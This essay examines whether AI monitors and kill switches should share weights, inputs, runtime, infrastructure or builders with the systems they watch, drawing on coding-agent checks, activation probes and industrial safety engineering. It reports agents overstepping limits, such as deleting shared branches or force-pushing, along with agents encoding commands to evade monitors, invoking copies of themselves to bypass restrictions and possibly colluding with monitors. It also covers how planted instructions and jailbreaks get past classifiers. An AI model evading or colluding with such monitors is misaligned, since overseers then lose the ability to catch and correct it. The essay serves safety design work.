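# Co-location and independence in AI monitors and kill mechanisms

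## What a monitor can share with the system it watches

An AI monitor evaluates another AI system's behaviour and can raise an alarm, block an action or order a stop. A kill mechanism carries out a stop order, by means ranging from ending a process to cutting power. Co-location means that a monitor shares weights, inputs, runtime, infrastructure or builders with the system it watches. This gives the monitor accurate and timely information, but one fault can then disable both. Separation makes shared faults rarer, but the monitor may react late, miss information or fall out of sync with the system. Designers hope separation will provide independence, which means that a failure of the system does not make a failure of its monitor or kill mechanism more likely.

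The running example here is a coding agent, an AI model that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In several products, an automatic check now reviews the riskier commands before they run. Anthropic calls the check in its coding agent, Claude Code, auto mode, and OpenAI calls the one in Codex Auto-review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sort of incident these checks are meant to prevent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may only have meant the copies on their own machine.

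### The three steps of a stop

If the check stops the coding agent's deletion, safety engineers would divide that stop into observing, deciding and acting. Rausand's textbook describes these steps in safety instrumented systems, the equipment that halts an industrial process when something goes wrong. Sensors detect the event, a logic solver decides how to respond, and final elements such as valves and circuit breakers carry out the response.

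Claude Code's check sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. It does not review most edits to files inside the project. Codex's reviewer looks only at requests to leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and were not reviewed, and the reviewer denied 7 of the other 720.

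A second model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default in Claude Code) decides whether to block the command by comparing it with a set of rules and with what the user asked for. A request to "clean up old branches" does not clearly authorise deleting anything on a shared server, so the model should block a command that would do so.

Claude Code then has to act on the verdict by not running the command and giving the agent a reason. This doesn't stop the agent, which can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there was no user to ask, the version Anthropic first described ended the process, but under the current documentation the agent continues without the blocked action. Codex is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it aborts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last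 fifty reviews.

A designer also has to decide what happens when the monitor stops responding. A system fails closed if it stops when the monitor or its connection is lost, and fails open if it continues. Claude Code fails closed when Anthropic's server returns no verdict on a command. But if the check is unavailable when a subagent (a helper working on part of the task) hands in its report, Claude Code fails open and lets the report through with a note advising the main agent to verify the work.

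### Five kinds of sharing

**Weights** are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. If the agent and monitor share weights, whatever led the agent to read "old branches" as including the shared server may lead the monitor to read it the same way. Claude Code normally avoids this by using a different model for the monitor. But when Sonnet 5 is unavailable or an organisation's policy excludes it, the monitor usually falls back to the session's own model, so the two can end up sharing weights without anyone changing the design. In Codex, the reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because the main agent's training to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. That is a good reason to separate the roles, but the two agents may still share weights.

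A monitor and the system it watches can share **inputs**, the material they both read. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives the example of three strong models that check a payment by reading the same forged invoice. The forgery fools all three even though their weights differ, so they amount to a single monitor. Zanolini tested twelve small models and four large ones on payment approvals. Every reliable way of getting a fraudulent payment approved worked through one source of evidence and fooled only the monitors that read that source. The result covers payments that a monitor can check against independent records, and may not carry over to fuzzier judgements.

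The two coding products differ in whether their monitors see command results. Anthropic withholds them from its check because hostile text tends to enter through them. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the check can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant results, so it has more information but is also more exposed to planted text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, that ran 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under Auto-review. This difference can't be credited to the choice of inputs, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no check at all.

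**Runtime** is the running program. A monitor inside the agent's process can catch each action as it happens, but if the process crashes, the monitor stops too. Claude Code is a mixed case because a separate model may decide whether to allow a command, but the same program blocks or runs it. Anthropic's default rules therefore block the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal window, which they treat as the agent changing its own oversight.

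**Infrastructure** is the machines, networks, power and accounts that the monitor and the system run on. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks commands as part of the same request that produces them. This saves a separate call, but a faulty network proxy that cuts the response short can also cut off the verdict.

A monitor and the system it watches can share **builders**, meaning the people and companies behind them, along with their methods and assumptions. Anthropic had tested its check in-house before it asked Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, to attack it for two weeks. Apollo found attacks that got through. After repairs, the check caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic never had access to, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

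A monitor can share one of these with the agent and not another. A copy of the agent's model on another server shares its weights and builders but not its runtime, and perhaps little of its infrastructure. It will survive a crash or power cut that takes down the agent, but it may well misread "old branches" the same way. A different company's model running in the agent's own process is less likely to repeat that misreading, but it will go down if the process crashes.

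Nuclear engineers worked out a similar division decades ago. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, which Preckshot wrote for the US regulator in 1994, lists human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment diversity. Signal diversity is close to having separate inputs, equipment diversity to separate infrastructure, and human diversity to separate builders. Preckshot thought the problem was urgent because of software. In analogue protection systems, engineers could usually assume that any shared failure would come from slow processes such as corrosion. But two copies of a program have the same fault from the day they are installed, and so do two copies of a model.

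### How a stop goes wrong

A missed stop is a failure to stop a dangerous action. In one pattern from Anthropic's tests, the user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history on the shared server, and the check allows it. In most of the missed stops Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

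Anthropic tried a version of the check that read only the agent's commands, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked harmless actions (false stops) that users had plainly asked for.

False stops and missed stops trade off against each other. In the design that Anthropic first described, a quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered only the flagged actions, so it could clear them but could not catch what the first stage had missed. With both stages, false stops fell to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but missed stops rose to 17% of 52 real dangerous actions.

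Desync is a mismatch between the monitor's information about what the system is doing and what the system is actually doing. For example, a command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless if everything has been saved and destructive if the user has unsaved work, but the text of the command is the same in both cases. Claude Code therefore looks up the project's state itself and passes it to the check before such a command runs. Desync can also arise after the check has approved a command, because users can install scripts that rewrite the command before it runs. Claude Code can deny an action when it detects this.

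Common-mode failure is the failure of several components together from one shared cause. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, calls this "common cause" failure (*common cause failures*, 2015) and uses "common mode" for different items that fail in the same way, whatever the causes (*common mode failures*, 2024). Preckshot treats the two terms as interchangeable.

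Suppose a user tells the coding agent Claude Code "don't push", meaning that it should not send its changes to the server. The check on the agent's actions rereads this instruction from the conversation each time, because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. Long conversations eventually need compacting to fit the model's limits, and if compaction drops that message, the agent and its check can both lose the instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which is stored outside the conversation.

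### Why the two error rates do not simply multiply

The chance of harm depends on how often the system errs and how often the monitor then fails to catch it:

P(harm) = P(system errs) × P(monitor misses | system errs)

Suppose an agent would issue a dangerous command on 1 task in 100, and its monitor would let a dangerous command through on 1 task in 100. If the two failures are independent, so that the tasks on which the agent errs are no harder for the monitor than the rest, harm occurs on 1 task in 10,000. If the monitor misses half of the agent's errors, harm occurs on 1 task in 200. If it misses all of them, harm occurs on 1 task in 100, the same rate as with no monitor.

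Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that if two safety channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, it doesn't follow that both will fail together only once in a million, even if different teams built them. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail on it too. An ambiguous request about branches is a hard demand in this sense.

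*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the same point for AI agents with a formula. The chance that two redundant parts both fail is the product of their failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the failures tend to occur together. Even a small dependence matters a lot when failures are rare. If each part fails 1 time in 100, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Reliability engineers often summarise such dependence with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner.

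The most useful figure in a monitor's test results is therefore its miss rate on errors the system really makes. Anthropic's first check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of real overeager actions. For an agent that errs on 1 task in 100, the synthetic rate would imply harm about once in 1,750 tasks, and the real rate about once in 590. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of action involved rather than from a weakness the agent and the check share, and with only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, using the synthetic rate in the formula would probably have underestimated the harm.

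"Misses" has to include failures at any of the three steps of the stop. If a monitor detects a bad deletion but its order to stop isn't carried out, the deletion still happens, so the kill mechanism also has to work when the system has gone wrong.

### Where the main designs fall

In trusted monitoring, operators watch a capable model with a different, usually weaker, model that they believe will not work against them. Zanolini gives the usual reason for this belief: the monitor is too weak to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a weaker model successfully monitoring a stronger one, but cautions that this does not show every weaker model could.

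In same-model self-critique, a model or another copy of it judges the model's output. This needs no second model, and the judge is as capable as the model that wrote the output, but a misunderstanding that affected the output may also affect the judgement.

Hardware-level shutdown stops an AI system through its chips, servers, network equipment or power supply. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that someone other than the AI's developer may control the switch, and that a shutdown at the infrastructure level can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

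| Design | Weights | Inputs | Runtime | Infrastructure | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique in the same session | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Self-critique by a copy on another server | Shared | Usually shared | Separate | Partly separate | Shared |
| Trusted monitoring | Separate | Usually shared in part | Usually separate | Often shared | Often shared |
| Claude Code's check | Separate by default, sometimes shared in fallback | Shared in part | Shared when acting | Largely shared | Shared |
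| Hardware-level shutdown | No model involved | None beyond the stop order | Separate | Shared | Often separate |

Hardware-level shutdown, which looks like the most independent design in the table, covers only the acting step. A monitor or person still has to observe the system and decide whether to shut it down, and the order may have to travel over the same network and machines it is supposed to switch off.

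Designers disagree about what a monitor should share with the system it watches. Some would put the monitor inside the system, where it can observe the most and is least likely to fall out of sync. Others would put it outside, on different weights and machines, because a monitor that fails along with the system is unavailable when it is most needed. A third group would observe from inside but leave the power to stop the system with something outside that the system's failure can't affect.

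## The case for keeping the monitor inside the system

The closest monitor to a system usually observes the most and can act the soonest. A more distant monitor can miss problems because it lacks information. Claude Code's check, for example, can't recognise an invented job name without command results. People who favour co-location accept that one fault can disable both the system and its monitor, but they claim that missing information causes more failures to stop the system than shared faults do.

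### Intrusion detectors on and off the host

Intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer for signs of a break-in, have long come in two kinds. A host-based detector runs on the computer, where it can track programs' requests to the operating system, check files for tampering and read logs. A network-based detector runs elsewhere and can examine only the traffic going in and out of the computer.

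*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes two ways to defeat a detector. Attackers can evade it by disguising what they do, or attack it by tampering with the detector or something it relies on. Host-based detectors are harder to evade than network-based ones, but easier to attack.

Collecting more traffic wouldn't fully fix the network detector's problem, because an attacker can craft traffic whose effect on the host can't be determined from the traffic alone. The coding agent's command to reset a project poses the same problem.

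Garfinkel and Rosenblum moved the detector into the hypervisor, the layer of software that lets several operating systems share one physical machine. They hoped this would give the detector a good view of the system while protecting it from attack. From there, a detector can read all of a guest system's memory, and malicious code in the guest can't easily reach the detector. But security rules concern files and running programs, which the detector has to reconstruct from the raw bytes in memory. The difficulty of doing this is called the semantic gap.

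*SoK* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014), a survey of tools that monitor a machine from outside, uses the example of listing the programs running on a Linux machine. Inside the machine, this takes one command. An outside tool has to find where Linux keeps its record of each program, apply the right layout to the raw bytes (a record has more than 50 fields, many pointing to other records), and follow the links from record to record. Even then the list may be incomplete, because malware can unlink its own record or run inside a legitimate program. The tool may also read the memory halfway through an update and raise a false alarm.

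Outside tools are slow as well. Searching a snapshot of memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so most tools search only periodically. They therefore discover a break-in after it has happened, and they can miss malware that appears and disappears between searches. A new version of Linux also comes out every two or three months, and each one may change the layout of the records.

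Toolmakers got around much of this by trusting the guest again. Some tools injected a small reporting program into the guest, and others relied on its operating system using its records in the normal way. According to Jain and colleagues, every existing solution to the semantic gap implicitly assumes that the guest operating system is benign, which often contradicts the reason for moving the detector outside. These tools were therefore less independent than their place outside the guest suggested, and they still had a slower and patchier view than a detector inside it.

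Text monitors for language models can also miss harmful content when they see only part of an exchange. Anthropic's older defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this split. In an illustrative example, the user disguises a question about making hydrochloric acid as a riddle about "winter's breath", and the model answers in the same terms. The answer looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the response.

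Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each response together with its prompt. Red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half the rate, though two is a small number for a comparison. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

### Lockstep processors

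Chip designers have taken co-location further than anyone else. A lockstep processor contains two identical cores that run the same program almost simultaneously, one of them only to check the other. Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *SafeLS*, and Arm's *Cortex M23 Dual Core Lockstep* (2023) describe similar designs. In SafeLS it works like this:

1. Both cores start in the same state. Arm advises resetting every register (a core's small internal stores), since leftover values could make two healthy cores disagree.
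2. The chip copies each input to both cores, but delays the checker's copy, typically by two or three clock cycles.
3. Both cores run the program.
4. The chip holds back the main core's output by the same delay and compares it with the checker's output.
5. If the outputs match, the chip passes on one copy. If they differ, it raises an interrupt, and software decides what to do. With only two cores, the chip can't determine which one was wrong.

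The delay protects against common-mode failure. A glitch in the shared power supply or clock affects both cores at once. If they were in identical states, it could cause the same error in each, and the comparison would miss it. With the delay, the glitch affects the cores at different points in the program and will probably cause different errors. Arm also recommends duplicating the comparator, because a fault in a single comparator could disable the whole check.

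Keeping the monitor close to what it checks makes fault detection faster. According to Arm, comparison on the chip can signal a fault within a few cycles, while two separate processors may need hundreds or thousands. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls lockstep the dominant mechanism at the most demanding automotive safety level, but also lists separate safety cores that supervise the main processors.

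Lockstep is good at catching random hardware faults, such as radiation flipping a bit in one core, but it misses design faults. If the program contains a bug, both cores execute it and agree on the result, which EEJournal's *Two Cores When One Won't Do* (2017) describes as correct but not desired. A mistake in the design of the core also goes undetected, because both cores share it.

A second copy of a coding agent would be better at catching errors from a faulty chip than a misread request, unless asking the model to review its work, rather than repeat it, changes the answer. To catch a design fault, the checker has to work differently from the system, but it can run in the same place.

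### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model runs. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. The probe turns these numbers into a score, for example the probability that a conversation is helping someone to build a weapon. The simplest kind is linear:

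score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights (one per activation), *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Designers differ on which activations to use. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads every layer of a Claude model to guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it did worse with fewer layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. These probes read one layer from the middle of the network and pass its activations through a small neural network before scoring them.

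To train a probe, developers collect conversations labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on them, save the activations and adjust the probe's weights until its scores fit the labels. The model itself doesn't change. (If its weights later change, the probe may need retraining.)

One difficulty is that a label usually covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score each token as it appears. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and one of them later turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because half the conversations that start this way carry the harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error a weight:

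weight of token t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

In this formula, z is the probe's raw score before σ. Tokens with high scores dominate the training, so the harmless opening can keep its low score with almost no penalty, but a confident alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a heavy one. During training they also average the raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't set off the alarm. The probe missed more attacks when they removed either technique.

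A probe that reads the model's activations adds little computation because the model has to compute them anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A text monitor may also have to reread the whole history at every step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the amount it reads then grows with the square of the number of messages, so a session ten times as long takes about a hundred times the reading.

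In a live service, a monitor adds other overhead besides arithmetic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe into the software that serves Reflection AI's model Beam, and released text to users only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor. When the probe shared one with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding more probes need not reduce output much further if they are simple enough. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 very small classifiers at once and kept 97–98% of normal output.

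A probe can also stop the model sooner than a monitor that waits for finished text. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes in two ways. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can end the request, though on vLLM, a widely used serving program, users should expect at least one more token after the one that triggered the alarm. A slow inline probe can also hold up every request that the model is processing in the same batch. An asynchronous probe adds no such delay, but it can only observe and report. If it falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest activations in its queue, so running in the same program as the model doesn't rule out desync.

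### What probes catch and miss

Activations can contain information that the text doesn't. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) gave harmful requests to small open models that reason in writing before they answer, and tested ways to predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be safe. A linear probe on the models' activations, trained on 100 examples, did better than GPT-4.1 and computer science graduate students who read the text. The text often misled readers because a model could write that a request was illegal and then fulfil it. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether an answer would be safe up to 50 sentences before the model gave it. The comparison with people used only 60 test cases, but the probe also beat the text monitors on the full data.

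Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on long sessions in which an agent uses tools. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. In one session, a user asked the agent to wipe a billing database and presented this as routine housekeeping. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's reasoning about it before the destructive command, while the text monitor flagged neither.

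The monitors' positions don't explain all of that 20-point gap. Reflection AI had trained the probe on over a million labelled passages about cyber misuse, whereas Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model working from a prompt. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. They also flagged fewer harmless coding sessions, though by a somewhat different procedure.

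Kramár and colleagues found more serious weaknesses. A basic linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden among large amounts of ordinary code, because averaging diluted the high scores. A redesigned probe, which scores short windows of text and keeps the highest result, missed 3%. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the redesigned probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when reading the same prompts. Access to the activations doesn't help much with attacks that the probe hasn't been trained to detect.

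A monitor that scores well on stored conversations may not make a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a critic distinguished good runs from bad ones very well but lowered an agent's success rate once it could intervene.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

These weaknesses are a reason to combine a probe with a text classifier. In a cascade, the probe screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a larger, more expensive model.

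Google DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to the larger model. Anthropic's system uses one threshold and sends every exchange that scores above it to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two raw scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

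| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse it looks for | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What it reads | Prompt and response | Prompt only |
| Larger model | Claude Haiku 4.5, with extra training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt |
| Share passed on | 5.5% of real traffic | About 8% of test cases |
| Computing cost | About 1/40 of the classifier that read every exchange | About 1/50 of running Flash on everything |

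Part of Anthropic's saving in compute came from newer models and better engineering. Its system used about an eighth as much compute as a cascade with a small text classifier in place of the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any version Cunningham and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind's cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. Google DeepMind's research has informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

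Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. A designer who already has one outside monitor may therefore gain more variety by adding an inside one than by adding a second outside one. This result concerns independence between monitors, and it doesn't show that the probe is independent of the model whose activations it reads. An attack that distorts those activations could affect both the model and the probe.

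### Using the strongest model as the monitor

Some designers extend co-location to the weights by having a company's best model monitor agents built on the same model or a closely related one. They argue that a monitor has to understand the work it checks, and that a much weaker model may be unable to follow what a strong agent is doing.

In 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. It said it used its most powerful models as monitors, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet, but it had not found any sabotage or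 scheming.

Independent evidence supports giving a monitor this much information. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors of some small experimental models did much worse when they could read only the models' actions and not their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites several studies in which access to the reasoning substantially improved monitoring, but warns that models sometimes leave the real cause of a decision out of their reasoning.

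The evidence for using the strongest model is more mixed. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of attacks in very long prompts, while the larger Flash missed 6%. But moving to the still larger Pro may not have helped. It missed 13% of those attacks and had a slightly higher overall error than Flash, though the researchers had given it very little room to reason.

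OpenAI's system also lacks some of the speed that co-location could provide. People reviewed its more serious alerts within 30 minutes, which is quick for an investigation but far too slow to stop an agent from deleting a branch.

Critics asked whether, if the latest model began to scheme, another copy of it would choose not to report it. An OpenAI employee agreed that this was a concern and said the company had to watch for collusion. OpenAI checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models. The employee also argued that the misbehaviour seen so far was mostly an obsession with completing the task, and that this gives a monitor no particular reason to hide an agent's misbehaviour.

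That answer seems reasonable for the models OpenAI had at the time, but it is partly circular. Some of the evidence that the models weren't scheming came from monitors built on those same models, and a scheming monitor would also have reported nothing.

### When the same fault reaches the monitor

The main objection to co-location is that whatever corrupts the host can also corrupt its monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe how an intruder who gains control of an ordinary computer's operating system can blind a detector running on it or make it report false information. Moving the detector into the kernel, the core of the operating system, helps only somewhat, because many systems let privileged users modify the kernel. Even when the detector crashes by accident, it usually fails open, meaning the computer keeps running unmonitored.

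The corresponding worry for probes is that a model's activations may no longer mean what they meant during training, either because of a new kind of jailbreak or because the model is working against its monitor. Alfano and colleagues treat the second possibility as an open question. They tested their probe on recorded attacks that had beaten Beam's other safeguards, and it cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had never faced the probe or received feedback from it, so they had no chance to adapt. Even so, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

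Defenders of co-location reply that an independent monitor with a poor view of the system misses things every day, not only when it has been corrupted. Network detectors can also fail open, letting traffic through unmonitored. If one crashes under heavy traffic, operators often can't cut the connection while it restarts, because many other computers depend on that connection.

Alfano and colleagues' figures give a rough sense of how much corruption the inside monitor can afford. Their probe missed 6.9% of harmful passages and the text monitor missed 27.3%. Suppose that in a fraction *c* of harmful cases, the same fault also disables the probe completely, while the text monitor is unaffected:

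probe's total miss rate = c + (1 − c) × 0.069

This reaches 27.3% when *c* is about 0.22. On these numbers, the probe is the better monitor unless more than about a fifth of harmful cases also disable it. The exact threshold is uncertain because the two monitors were trained differently, but an inside monitor can evidently share quite a few faults with its system and still be the better choice.

The reply works best for accidents, where *c* depends on how often a shared fault occurs. It is much weaker against an adversary, because someone who finds a way to blind the probe will use it every time. *c* then approaches 1, however rarely that failure would have occurred by chance. Garfinkel and Rosenblum described this problem in 2003, when intruders were increasingly tampering with the kernel and the tools administrators used to inspect their machines.

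## The case for a separate monitor

A monitor matters most when the system it watches has already gone wrong, so people who favour separation are wary of figures for average performance. A probe inside a model may catch 93% of harmful passages in a test, but that figure is unreliable during a fault that also disables the probe. Supporters of separation will accept a monitor with less information about the system if its working parts don't depend on that system.

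### Watchdog timers

The simplest safeguard of this kind is a watchdog timer, which resets a processor if its countdown reaches zero. A healthy program restarts the countdown at regular intervals, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, it stops restarting the countdown, and the timer resets the processor. As Analog Devices' *Comparison of Internal and External Watchdog Timers* points out, the timer can't act until its countdown ends, so designers should make the countdown as short as they can.

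Nearly every microcontroller (a small processor built into a device) has a watchdog timer on the chip. It is cheap, but it usually counts the ticks of the processor's own clock. DigiKey's *The Growing Importance of Watchdog Functionality in MCU Applications* describes how static electricity can stop that clock, freezing both the program and the countdown, so the timer never reaches zero. Runaway code, which has jumped to instructions it shouldn't be running, can also interfere with a timer on the same chip.

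An external watchdog is a separate chip with its own clock. If the processor's clock stops, the kicks stop too, but the watchdog keeps counting down and then resets the processor. In a safety manual for some of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2024) explains that an external watchdog reduces common-mode failure because its clock, reset and power are separate from those of the system it monitors. The company strongly recommends using one in addition to the on-chip watchdogs. Engineers who use both can give the internal timer a tight deadline to catch ordinary hangs and the external timer a looser one to catch the rarer faults that also disable the internal timer.

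A separate clock doesn't help if the program runs on time and does the wrong thing. A program stuck in a loop that includes the kick will look healthy. Some watchdogs therefore also react to kicks that come too early, as In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* describes. Others check that the program's steps happen in the right order. But no watchdog would detect a coding agent deleting the wrong branches at its normal pace.

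### Separating control from protection

Nuclear plants apply the same idea to systems that do need to measure plant conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes control systems, which keep temperature and pressure within their normal range, from protection systems, which shut down ("trip") the reactor or start emergency cooling when a reading passes a limit. According to the NRC's *Item A-47*, only protection systems count as safety-related.

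Criterion 24 of the NRC's General Design Criteria limits how far a nuclear plant's control and protection systems may overlap. If any single part of the control system fails, or any single part shared by the two systems fails or is out of service, what remains must still meet all the reliability, redundancy and independence requirements for the protection system. Designers must also limit the connections between the two systems so that they don't significantly impair safety.

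This rule allows some sharing. Suppose a reactor trips when any two of its pressure sensors read too high, and the control system also uses one of those sensors. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system may respond by raising the pressure. One fault has then created a danger and removed one of the sensors that should detect it. With three sensors, the reactor can now trip only if both of the others work. Criterion 21 forbids a design in which a single failure disables protection, so a designer who shares a sensor needs to add a fourth. The reactor can then lose another sensor and still trip.

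Two neighbouring criteria cover other ways to lose protection. Criterion 22 requires designers to vary the components and their principles of operation as far as is practical, so that one event doesn't disable every channel. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state the designer can show is acceptable, if it loses power or is disconnected. A system that shuts down the reactor in either case fails closed.

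The NRC wants more separation where a failure could do more harm. Its guidance for research reactors and similar facilities is based on the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separation, though high-power test reactors may need it.

Refineries and chemical plants follow a similar rule in IEC 61511, an international standard that distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which stops it. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, calls separation between the two a fundamental requirement and says it reduces common-cause, common-mode and systematic failures. The standard itself requires separation only if a company doesn't build its control system to the safety standard. The control system must then be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. Other clauses in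 the IEC (2003) text cover counting the control system as a layer of protection and preventing common-cause failures.

In practice, plants don't always keep safety functions separate from ordinary ones. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the safety consultancy Kenexis, says the standard "immediately" relaxes its own separation rule, and discusses plants where both kinds of function run on the same logic solver. When several functions share a valve in a fired heater, the valve must meet the strictest reliability level any of them needs.

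In both industries, a designer who wants to share a part has to show either that enough protection remains without it or that the part is good enough for safety work. Claude Code's check would have trouble meeting the first condition. The same program runs the agent's commands and blocks them, so if it fails, only a sandbox or the server's own permissions could still block them.

### The Therac-25

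The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The designers of an earlier model, the Therac-20, had added a computer to a machine that could already run safely without one. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The software that set up a treatment now also did much of the checking. AECL apparently left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It put the probability of the computer selecting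 the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a bug made the software fail to register a correction made during that time. One part of the program positioned the equipment for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient was prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

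The console showed a dose far too low because the radiation had overwhelmed the machine's sensors. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. The same bug caused another overdose at the same hospital the month after the first, and that patient died within three weeks.

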